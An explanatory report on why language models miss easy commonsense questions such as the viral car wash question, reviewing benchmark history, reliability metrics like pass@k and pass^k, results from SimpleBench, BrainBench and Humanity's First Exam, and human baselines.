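# Why language models fail easy commonsense questions despite high benchmark scores

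## What are these questions, and what counts as common sense?

Commonsense reasoning means drawing everyday conclusions about objects, people and events from unstated facts. For example, most people who are told that Simon heard the lawn mower infer that the mower was close to him and probably outdoors. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) gives this as an example of knowledge that seems trivial to humans. Researchers have tried to build this ability into computers since the 1950s. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now get nearly perfect scores on the standard tests of it, but they still give wrong answers to some questions that most adults can answer in seconds.

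*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) is one of those tests, built to measure physical common sense. In one ordinary item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the answerer chooses whether to blow into a tin can or a trash bag before closing it with a rubber band.

In February 2026, a question about a simple errand spread across social media. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the person who first posted it had tried four chat assistants, and all four advised walking.

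The pillow question takes about three steps of reasoning. A pillow has to give under the head. A trash bag is thin and flexible, so it swells when someone blows into it and stays soft once the band closes the neck. A tin can is rigid, so blowing into it won't change its shape. The answerer needs to know something about bags and cans, but the question names both objects, and nothing in the wording suggests that the can is the right answer.

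The car wash question needs no more knowledge than that, but the knowledge it needs is less obvious from the wording. The user wants a clean car, and the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. It is presumably with the user, 50 metres away. Walking would leave it behind, so the user should drive, whether the distance is 5 metres or 5 kilometres. Yet the distance is the only figure in the question, and on most errands 50 metres would be reason enough to walk. In *I want to wash my car*, a poll published by the company Opper AI, one reply from the model Llama 3.3 70B recommended walking because it is healthier, better for the environment and saves the trouble of finding a parking spot, which would be sensible advice for an errand that didn't require the car.

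Li and colleagues describe these questions in terms of a surface cue and a hidden constraint. A surface cue is a salient feature of the wording that usually goes with one answer, such as a short distance, a low price, a quick method, or a shop whose name seems to match the task. A hidden constraint is an unstated fact that rules out the answer the cue suggests, for example that the nearby pharmacy cannot fill the prescription or that the cheap copy shop cannot certify the document. A presence constraint is a hidden constraint that requires some object to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. Surface-heuristic substitution means answering by the rule that the cue suggests instead of working out what the question requires.

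A small edit can remove a hidden constraint. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they don't need the car there, so walking is the better choice. Li and colleagues call the original question the active version and the edited one the removed version. Another of their edits only changes "couch" to "lamp", which removes the constraint because a person can carry a lamp.

### What a language model does with a question

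A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that whatever actually came next receives a higher probability. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it responds to a question with an answer instead of more questions of the same kind.

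To produce a reply, the program picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves chance. Suppose that after the car wash question a model gives "walk" a probability of 0.7 and "drive" 0.3. Over many fresh runs with the same wording, it will recommend driving about three times in ten, although the model has not changed. Real models vary in this way. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the user felix089 gave each model the same prompt ten times, starting fresh each time, and GPT-5 answered correctly seven times.

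Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It then computes the answer from text that includes those steps. If the model writes that the car must be at the car wash, the probability of "drive" should rise.

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key. In this report, a standard benchmark is one that is fixed and public. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, accuracy can mean two things. Single-try accuracy (pass@1) is the average share of questions answered correctly on one attempt. All-tries accuracy (pass^k) is the share answered correctly on every one of k attempts. If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of being right on all four of four attempts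 is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A model with high single-try accuracy can therefore still be unreliable.

This is one reason to separate competence from performance. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion under given conditions. An accountant who adds up a column wrongly at midnight can still add, and a pupil who guesses correctly on a two-option test has not shown that ability. Test scores and screenshots of mistakes are both records of performance, so drawing a conclusion about competence from either requires some further argument. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a study from Google, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether models fail elementary tasks because they lack the underlying capability or because they do not use it consistently.

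### From the advice taker to the crowd-written benchmarks

Artificial intelligence researchers have struggled with unstated knowledge almost since the field began. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) observed that programmers were making progress on problems that require high intelligence in humans, but no program could yet do the simple verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. He proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce new sentences from them. By his definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows.

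McCarthy's worked example was also about walking and driving. Someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the program should conclude that the first thing to do is walk to the car. In the discussion printed with McCarthy's paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel granted for the sake of argument that a machine might store countless millions of facts, but asked how it would pick out the few that serve as premises. He did not think any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for every problem. McCarthy replied that the example was meant to help people think about the kinds of reasoning involved. He said that the conceptual difficulties already arose at that level of simplicity, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity later.

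Ten years later, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a more exact version of this difficulty, called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. One can deduce from these rules alone that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because nothing rules out a change of colour during the move. One can add rules that moving leaves colour unchanged and that painting leaves position unchanged, but M kinds of action and N properties require almost M × N such rules. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would require nearly 100,000, most of them too obvious for anyone to mention.

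In these terms, the car wash question depends on a non-effect, because walking to the car wash moves the walker but not the car.

Logicians have more or less solved the technical problem with formal systems that assume things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Bar-Hillel's worry about relevance has been harder to resolve. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there was one in the cup, but it cannot check every fact it has stored. Philosophers still disagree about how any reasoner manages this. A language model does not keep its knowledge as a list of sentences in logic, so the original frame problem does not apply to it, but its answers still have to reflect the one relevant fact among many irrelevant ones.

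By the 2010s the practical question was how to test for such an ability. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. They thought the Turing test rewarded evasion. The new test was named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. A Winograd schema mentions two parties and then uses a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either, and the answerer has to say which one it means. Replacing one "special" word with an "alternate" reverses the answer.

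Their best-known schema begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answerer has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The trophy is supposed to go inside the suitcase, and an object doesn't fit when it is larger than the space available, so "too big" must describe the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the suitcase the answer, though the sentence still makes sense and the reasoning about fitting is the same.

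The sentences are paired so that a program can't do well with shortcuts that ignore the changed word. For example, a program that always chose the noun nearest to the pronoun would answer "suitcase" both times and be right once. A real test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so such a program can expect to score 50%. Levesque and colleagues also excluded schemas in which the changed word reveals the answer by itself. If a sentence says that some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a reader hardly needs the rest of the sentence, since pills cannot be pregnant.

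The challenge remained difficult for some years. At the only formal contest, in 2016, the best entry got 58% correct, according to the organisers' page, New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. By 2019 language models had passed 90% on the public collection of schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces this history in detail and concludes that solving the challenge does not establish common sense. Two of its co-authors, Davis and Morgenstern, had helped to devise the challenge.

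Good schemas were also slow to write. Davis found that he could write about three an hour, and the public collection never grew beyond a few hundred sentences. Researchers who wanted thousands of questions turned to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Four of the resulting benchmarks come up repeatedly in the debate about language models.

- In CommonsenseQA, the answerer picks one of five answers to a short question about everyday concepts, such as where one would not want a fox (a hen house, rather than England or the mountains).
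- HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, consists of descriptions to continue: a woman is chasing a dog around outside to give it a bath, and one of four endings, three of them machine-written, is the plausible one.
- PIQA gives a physical goal and two methods, as with the pillow; to find something lost on a carpet, one should cover the end of the vacuum cleaner with a hair net and not with a solid seal.
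- WinoGrande, by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, turns the Winograd format into filling a blank with one of two names: Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so which of them had less time to get ready for school?

| Benchmark | Questions | Score by guessing | People | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% |
| HellaSwag | about 70,000 | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% |
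| PIQA | about 21,000 | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% |
| WinoGrande | about 44,000 | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% |

The figures for people are human baselines, which are people's measured scores on the same questions under stated conditions. Those conditions affect the scores. For example, the HellaSwag and PIQA baselines measure the accuracy of a majority vote among several people, which hides individual mistakes.

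### The puzzle and the proposed explanations

The gaps in the last two columns have since closed, and the contrast McCarthy noticed in 1959 has become much starker. Kelly and colleagues report that by November 2026, frontier models had reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the main university programming contest and made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The models had also formalised the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and related patterns, in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Kelly and colleagues point out that the same models can still fail at tasks people consider routine. One of their prompts shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what models can and cannot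 do the "jagged frontier".

The proposed explanations do not all exclude one another. Some concern the models and others concern the tests.

- Standard benchmarks contain artefacts, accidental clues in an item that give away the answer, so that a model can score well without the intended reasoning.
- Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, lets a model reproduce answers that it could not have worked out.
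- Models practise surface-heuristic substitution, and go wrong whenever a hidden constraint overrules the cue.
- Some correct answers reflect a general lean towards the cautious option, which happens to be right when a hidden constraint applies.
- Models lack the relevant knowledge, because people rarely write down what everybody knows and a system trained on text has never handled a car or a pillow.
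- Models have the knowledge and fail to bring it to bear on a particular run or a particular wording.
- Models settle on an answer before writing out enough intermediate steps, or under a prompt that does not direct them to look for unstated conditions.
- Training itself instils the errors, since predicting the next word favours familiar patterns over deliberation and human raters pass on their own biases, two causes that appear in the survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*.
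- The failures understate what models can do, because people share the most absurd ones, some of the questions are ambiguous, and people get some of them wrong as well.

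## How often do current models fail easy questions?

Tang notes in *BrainBench* (2026) that the best models now make about as few mistakes as people do on most of the standard benchmarks. When nearly every answer is right, it is hard to see which kinds of mistake remain. Several people have therefore collected questions that adults find easy and models get wrong.

Across four tests of easy questions, dating from 2024 to November 2026, the failure rate fell quickly. On the most recent, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the best model answers wrongly about once in 45 tries. Rates were far higher on the earlier tests, partly because the models were weaker and partly because the questions differed in kind.

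### Trick questions from 2024 to 2026

The longest record comes from SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Philip, who makes the AI Explained videos, wrote the questions, which cover how objects move and change over time, how people behave towards each other, and wording that invites a hasty answer. *Simple Bench* claimed in 2024 that bright high-school students could score over 90%, while the leading models scored under 50%.

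In the set-up described by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, each model answers 213 questions five times, and its score is its average accuracy on a single try. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. The prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning and includes text meant to make models without a reasoning mode write out their steps. The scores are therefore closer to a model's best performance than to what a user would get by typing in the question alone.

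All 13 models in an early tally on SimpleBench's site scored below 83.7%, the average for a sample of nine people. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model and one of the first with a reasoning mode, scored 41.7%. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the table with 76.4%, 14 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic's Claude Fable then scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench site at first described this as the best score of any model, but still below the human score of 83.7%. By 21 November 2026, the site's editors had crossed out that statement and the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". These edits imply that a newer model has beaten the human score.

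Exactly when models cross the human average matters little, because the 1.8 points between Claude Fable and that average amount to about four of the 213 questions. A score near 80% on a test of that length is uncertain by roughly five points either way. The rise from 41.7% to more than 80% is much too large to be explained by that uncertainty, but a model that scores 81.9% still gets nearly one in five questions wrong.

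An average over five runs also doesn't show whether the model misses the same questions each time. Claude Fable might answer the same 82% of the questions correctly on every run, in which case a user could learn which questions to avoid. Or it might have the same 0.819 chance on each question every time, in which case it would get only 0.819⁵, or 37%, of them right on all five runs, and a user couldn't predict which ones it would miss. Distinguishing these cases requires counting how often the model gets each question right across repeated runs.

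### The car wash question, asked 583 times

In February 2026, while the car wash question was going round social media, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, did such a count for that one question. He sent it to 53 models through a gateway run by Opper AI, which passes requests on to many companies' systems. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. It got no other instructions, and every setting stayed at the provider's default. (This is the test in which GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten.)

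On a single run, 11 models correctly chose driving and 42 chose walking. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of Anthropic's nine models to answer correctly, and GPT-5 was the only one of OpenAI's twelve. Three of Google's eight models were right, and all seven Llama and Mistral models were wrong. The wrong answers were very similar, and their main argument for walking was the short distance.

Wunderlich then asked every model the same question ten more times, starting fresh each time.

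| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | including Kimi K2.5 (5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all Llama and Mistral models |

The scores in this round add up to 106 correct answers out of 530, or 20%, about the same as the 21% in the first round. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse", but he had changed the standard and now asked which models were right every time.

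Besides single-try and all-tries accuracy, a third useful measure is at-least-once accuracy (pass@k), the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. Wunderlich asked only one question, so his data give shares of models instead of shares of questions. Twenty of the 53 models were right at least once in ten attempts, and five were right all ten times. The same 530 answers therefore support saying that 38% of models can solve the problem, that models solve it 20% of the time, and that 9% of models solve it reliably. Headlines about such tests often give only one of these numbers.

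Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. A model with a 26% chance of answering correctly would get all ten wrong about one time in twenty, and a model with a 74% chance would get all ten right equally often. Wunderlich concludes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models at the bottom. That is too strong for at least one of them, because Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose the correct answer, driving, in the single run and walking in all ten reruns.

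Sonar's responses also show that a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Its first response recommended driving because walking burns calories, producing the food to replace them causes pollution, and driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In the reruns, it gave the same argument but recommended walking. Neither version's reasoning included the need to have the car at the car wash. Sonar Pro, which got four out of ten right, also relied on calories when it recommended driving.

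Some wrong answers included part of the correct reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

The figure of 11 out of 53 is limited as a measure of the state of the art because it depends on which models Wunderlich included. His list mixed the newest systems with small or old ones such as GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o. Newer and larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5 usually chose driving, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. Because the test was a single question with two possible answers, a model could get a perfect score by favoring "drive" for any reason. Only about seven in ten people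 chose driving when given the same two choices.

### A hundred questions in twenty categories

Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, tests whether the car wash failure was an isolated case. It has 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories, and each category targets a different shortcut that leads to a wrong answer. Tang drew the categories from earlier tests, online collections of AI mistakes and his own trials.

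The category closest to the car wash question is "implicit physical constraint", which covers what the previous section called a presence constraint. In one question, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model has to say whether to walk or sail there. Other categories have little to do with distance. In "broken device self-reference", a user whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. In "wrong vantage point", the model has to notice that the observer couldn't see the thing in question from where they would be. Some questions are one or two lines long, and others hide the trap in a longer story that includes confident but bad advice from an expert.

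Tang tested four Claude models and four GPT models. He asked each question separately, with no system prompt or worked examples, and used another language model to judge whether the reply reached the right conclusion. He had no human baseline and relied on his own judgement that the questions were trivially easy for people.

Tang states that every model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 answers per model. But he also gives a total of 300 responses per model, and his leaderboard counts correct answers out of 300, which means three runs. Every published percentage fits three runs, and some are impossible with ten. Each category has five questions, so ten runs would give 50 answers per model, and every category score would be an even percentage. Tang's scores include 7%, 47%, 73%, 87% and 93%, which are 1, 7, 11, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 15, rounded.

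This affects what Tang calls consistency, the share of questions that a model got right on all three of its runs. Consistency is an easier standard than Wunderlich's all-tries accuracy, which requires ten correct attempts. The last column below cubes each model's single-try accuracy to show what its consistency score would be if it had the same chance of success on every question.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Right on all three tries | Expected if all questions were equally hard |
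|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning mode | 80.3% | 74.0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning mode | 74.0% | 64.0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 6% |

All eight models were much more consistent than they would have been if every question were equally difficult. They got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. The best model gave 241 correct answers across three runs. It got 74 questions right on every run, which accounts for 222 of those answers. The other 19 were spread over the remaining 26 questions, with at most two per question, so the model got between 10 and 19 of these questions right at least once and the other 7 to 16 wrong on every run.

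A good part of the best model's failures in March 2026 recurred when the question was asked again. Three questions got no correct answer from any model on any run. Tang interprets these as blind spots that the models share, but the questions could also have debatable answers. Without human scores, there is no way to tell.

The presence-constraint questions were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%. Tang describes this as near chance, although chance would be 50% for a choice between walking and sailing. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, lowered the average considerably by getting none of these questions right. The other six averaged 53%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning mode, got 11 answers out of 15. It had correctly chosen driving all ten times on the car wash question in Wunderlich's test, but evidently did less well on similar questions. However, the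 category has only five questions, so a single difficult one makes a large difference.

At the other end, the models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth. Tang suggests that classic puzzles of this type, such as lily pads that double every day until they cover a pond, are common in training data. No model was strong or weak in every category. Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode answered every question correctly in five categories but only 40% in two others, "wrong vantage point" and "semantic scope trick". In the second of these, the answer depends on which part of the question a word such as "exactly" applies to.

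Tang also translated the test into Chinese to check whether the failures came from English phrasing. The average score fell only slightly, from 66.6% to 64.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning mode rose from 77.3% to 83.3%, the highest score of any model in either language.

With a hundred questions, a score of 80% is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the order of the top six models is uncertain, but they clearly outscore GPT-4o. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 39.7%, while OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Yet in March 2026 the best available score on these questions was still about 15 points below human scores on HellaSwag or PIQA, where models had nearly caught up with people.

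### Sixteen right answers in a row

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam (Kelly et al.) on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Humanity's First Exam is meant to measure reliability on elementary tasks, so it requires a model to succeed on close variants of a question as well as on repeated runs.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of a seed question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In 79 families, the prompts combine text and an image (316 prompts), and in the other 57 they are text only (228 prompts) (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One image shows a neon sign, and the model has to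 list the colour of the third letter of each word.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, which according to Faisal had no system prompt, web search or ability to run code. Five models from the spring of 2026 had between them given at least one wrong answer to each seed question, so the exam started out harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. Google keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers cannot train on them.

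The main score, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4, is a strict form of all-tries accuracy. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is the at-least-once version, which gives credit if the model solves the family in any of the four attempts. The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass^4. A wide gap means that a model often fails at tasks it has shown it can do.

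The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and all five solved every family at least once. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Faisal reports strict scores of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model. Astra's strict score gives it a Family Reliability Gap of 7.6 points, and the widest gap among the 18 models was 80.1 points.

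Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra a single-try accuracy of 97.8%, which fits the range in Kelly and colleagues' paper. Comparing this figure with the model's strict score helps show how its mistakes are distributed. If every answer independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Astra's actual strict score is 92.4%. For the top five models as a group, with single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, the same calculation would predict strict scores of 52% to 72%, but their actual scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

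Astra gave 16 answers in each of 136 families, or 2,176 in total, and its error rate of 2.2% means about 48 were wrong. If these errors were spread at random, they would affect around 41 families, but they occur in only about 10. Within those families, Astra gets roughly 29% of the answers wrong, or between four and five out of 16. It makes no mistakes in the other 126 or so.

Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps, because small error rates compound. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would be more likely to fail than succeed once a task reached 23 steps. But Astra's errors are not independent. It could complete a much longer task made up of steps it handles well, and it could fail at once on a short task that included a step from one of the ten bad families.

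On BrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 got at least 7 of Tang's 100 questions wrong on all three runs, whereas Astra solved every one of Google's families at least once. Astra's result suggests that the leading models' failures come more from inconsistency than from a missing ability. However, at-least-once accuracy also rewards luck. Someone who guesses between two answers will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. Most of Google's questions are not choices between two options, but some, such as how many mugs are in a picture, have only a few plausible answers.

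The Family Reliability Gap adds little information to the strict score. Across 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that Kelly and colleagues compare, family pass@4 ranges only from 98.5% to 100%, so the gap is practically 100 minus the strict score. Because there are only 136 families, the best model's strict score is uncertain by about four or five points either way. This makes the order of models with similar scores unclear, but not the difference between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

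To keep the exam difficult, Google is running a competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam. Scores on those versions will not be directly comparable with the first scores.

### How much of the gap remains in text questions

SimpleBench, the car wash question and BrainBench all consist of text, so the relevant comparison from Humanity's First Exam is how often the leading models now fail its text questions. Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, which leaves 27% for all other errors.

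This gives a rough estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets about 22 of every 1,000 answers wrong. If 27% of its errors are non-visual, as they are for all 18 models combined, that is about 6 errors. Text-only prompts make up 42% of the exam, or 420 of the 1,000 answers, so even if all 6 errors fell on text-only prompts, Astra would get 1.4% of those prompts wrong. The same reasoning gives 2.6% for models at the lower end of the top five, which have 96% accuracy overall. The weakest assumption is that the 27% applies to the leading models. Their mix of errors may be different, and is probably more visual, since Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning reduced text errors much more than visual ones.

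In March 2026, the best model on BrainBench got 19.7% of its answers wrong. An error rate of 1.4% to 2.6% by November would be about a tenth of that (7% to 13%).

That figure compares different questions, however, and SimpleBench gives a less encouraging one with the questions held constant. Its best model was wrong 23.6% of the time in November 2025, the closest available result to early 2026. A model that has just passed the human baseline is wrong up to 16.3% of the time, so up to 70% of the mistakes could remain even though the gap between the best model and the average person has closed. Some of those mistakes may be unavoidable, since people also miss about one SimpleBench question in six.

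The two estimates differ mainly because they are based on different kinds of questions. Many of the text tasks in Humanity's First Exam require following an explicit instruction, such as manipulating symbols by a rule or answering in a restricted format. SimpleBench and BrainBench rely more on wording that points to the wrong answer. The best models of late 2026 rarely get a plain text question wrong, so a tenth is a reasonable estimate for tasks of that sort. The proportion left is probably higher for questions built around a misleading cue, but there is less evidence for it.

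Existing tests include few questions of the kind that started the debate. Only 16 of Google's 544 prompts, in four families, test commonsense and physical reasoning, a category that Kelly and colleagues describe as basic physics, gravity and whether objects continue to exist when out of sight. A model could get all 16 wrong and still score 97% overall, so a high total is compatible with frequent failure on questions like the car wash one. Tang's presence-constraint category has five questions.

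## Do people answer these questions correctly?

Tang introduces BrainBench with a customer who has to return a rental car to an agency across the street. He writes that "every human immediately recognizes" the need to drive. Tang did not test this, but Wunderlich tested the car wash question on 10,000 people through Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgements from large numbers of people. He reports that 71.5% chose driving, far fewer than he had expected.

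People have also taken two of the other three tests of easy questions.

| Test | People's score | Who answered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash question | 71.5% | 10,000 people on Rapidata's platform | One question, two buttons, no context |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | Nine people | Some of the 213 questions, six options each |
| Humanity's First Exam | 90.8% | Independent raters | One attempt; at least three of four raters had to get each seed question right |
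| BrainBench | None | Nobody | Tang's own judgement that the questions are easy |

### Why the human scores differ

With 10,000 people, chance would move the car wash result by less than one percentage point either way, but the conditions matter much more. Wunderlich writes that participants had "two buttons and no time to think". He does not report who they were, whether anyone paid them for correct answers or whether Rapidata checked that they were paying attention. People who gain nothing from a right answer have little reason to read carefully, and some probably press a button without reading.

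But careless clicking is unlikely to explain all the wrong answers. Someone who clicks at random chooses "drive" half the time. If a fifth of the participants did this, they would account for 1,000 of the 2,850 wrong answers, and only 77% of the other 8,000 people would have chosen "drive". Random clicking could explain every wrong answer only if 57% of the participants did it.

The models also had an advantage because they had to give their reasoning, while people only pressed a button. Some people might have noticed that they needed to bring the car if they had been asked to write down why they would walk to the car wash.

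GPT-5 gave the right answer, driving, in seven of ten runs, and about seven in ten people chose it when 10,000 were asked once each. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 is about as reliable as the average human, but the human score doesn't show how consistently each person would answer. Perhaps about seven in ten people would choose driving every time and the rest never would, in which case hardly anyone would be as inconsistent as GPT-5. It is fairer to compare the people with all 53 models on their single run, when 21% chose driving.

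SimpleBench's participants worked under better conditions, but there were only nine of them. According to a summary by the browser company Tabbit, they were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes about 225 answers, so their average is uncertain by roughly five points either way, and by more if the participants differed much in ability. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over them in September 2026, 86.6% to 83.7%, is well within that margin. The human average is also lower than the 90% or more that Philip had said people could score.

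The way questions were selected for Humanity's First Exam raised the human score. According to Faisal, a seed question stayed in the exam only if no more than one of its four raters got it wrong. This rule removes questions that people find hard, but it also removes some on which the raters had bad luck. Suppose people get a question right 80% of the time. It has an 82% chance of passing, and if it passes, the four raters' average score on it will be 87.5%. A new group of raters would average about 80%. If every question were equally hard, a true accuracy of about 87% would produce the reported 90.8%.

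Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their paired questions. They used the same ratings to choose which questions to keep and to calculate the human score, so they call the score "optimistic". They also dropped scenarios in which both actions remained acceptable.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions for Humanity's First Exam in a way that favoured people, and they also put models at a disadvantage by keeping only seed questions that some model had got wrong. The top five models still had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98% and made fewer mistakes than the average rater.

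The raters' 90.8% accuracy is not comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score of 92.4%, which counts a family as correct only if all 16 answers are right. If mistakes were random, a rater with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 right in only 21% of families. People's mistakes are probably not random, so their strict score could be much higher than that.

A group of people also does better than its individual members. If four raters answered each of the 136 seed questions, 90.8% accuracy means that 50 of their 544 answers were wrong. Questions stayed in the exam only if at most one rater got them wrong, so those errors were on 50 different questions, more than a third of the exam. Yet the majority of raters was right on every question. It may therefore be true that most people can answer each question correctly and that almost everyone who takes the whole exam gets at least one wrong.

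Tang assumes that an average adult would answer every BrainBench question correctly within seconds, but some of the categories make that doubtful. "Naive physics error" covers misconceptions about physics, which models could pick up from text because people hold them. "Default assumption hijack" includes assuming that a surgeon is a man, and another category tests the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists know all of these as human mistakes, and a sample of adults would almost certainly make some of them.

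### Is the car wash question ambiguous?

Some people who chose walking may have read the question carefully and understood it differently. When the question spread online, defenders of the models blamed its wording. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one defender who called the question a "stupid and unclear example".

This complaint has a basis in the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and so look for an interpretation that makes the remark relevant and informative. Someone whose dirty car is parked at home has no need to ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash. A listener who assumes the question is worth asking may therefore think that the owner left the car at the car wash earlier and wants to go back to it, or is asking whether 50 metres is too short a distance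 to justify starting a car.

This could explain some of the human answers, since people who could only choose between two buttons couldn't state their assumptions. It explains the models' answers less well, because they gave reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 treated the car as already at the car wash when it advised walking there and then driving through. But another reply, quoted by IBM, implies that the car is at home, because it recommends walking on the grounds that starting the car, pulling out and finding a parking spot would take longer. Llama 3.3 70B also mentioned parking.

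The effort interpretation fits these replies better, but they are still not good advice. The user begins by saying that they want to wash the car, so even a listener who thought the question was about effort should have mentioned that walking would leave the car behind.

If uncertainty about where the car is causes the wrong answer, stating its location should fix it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested something close to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a car wash 100 metres away, running 20 trials per condition. Given only the question, Claude never chose driving. It chose driving in 6 trials (30%) when the prompt included the car's model, location and parking status, and in 17 trials (85%) when the prompt instead told it to set out the situation and the task before deciding on an action.

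The model was wrong in 14 of 20 trials even when told where the car was, so ambiguity about the location was not the main cause of its failure. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, and the true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Even at 54%, the model would be wrong almost half the time.

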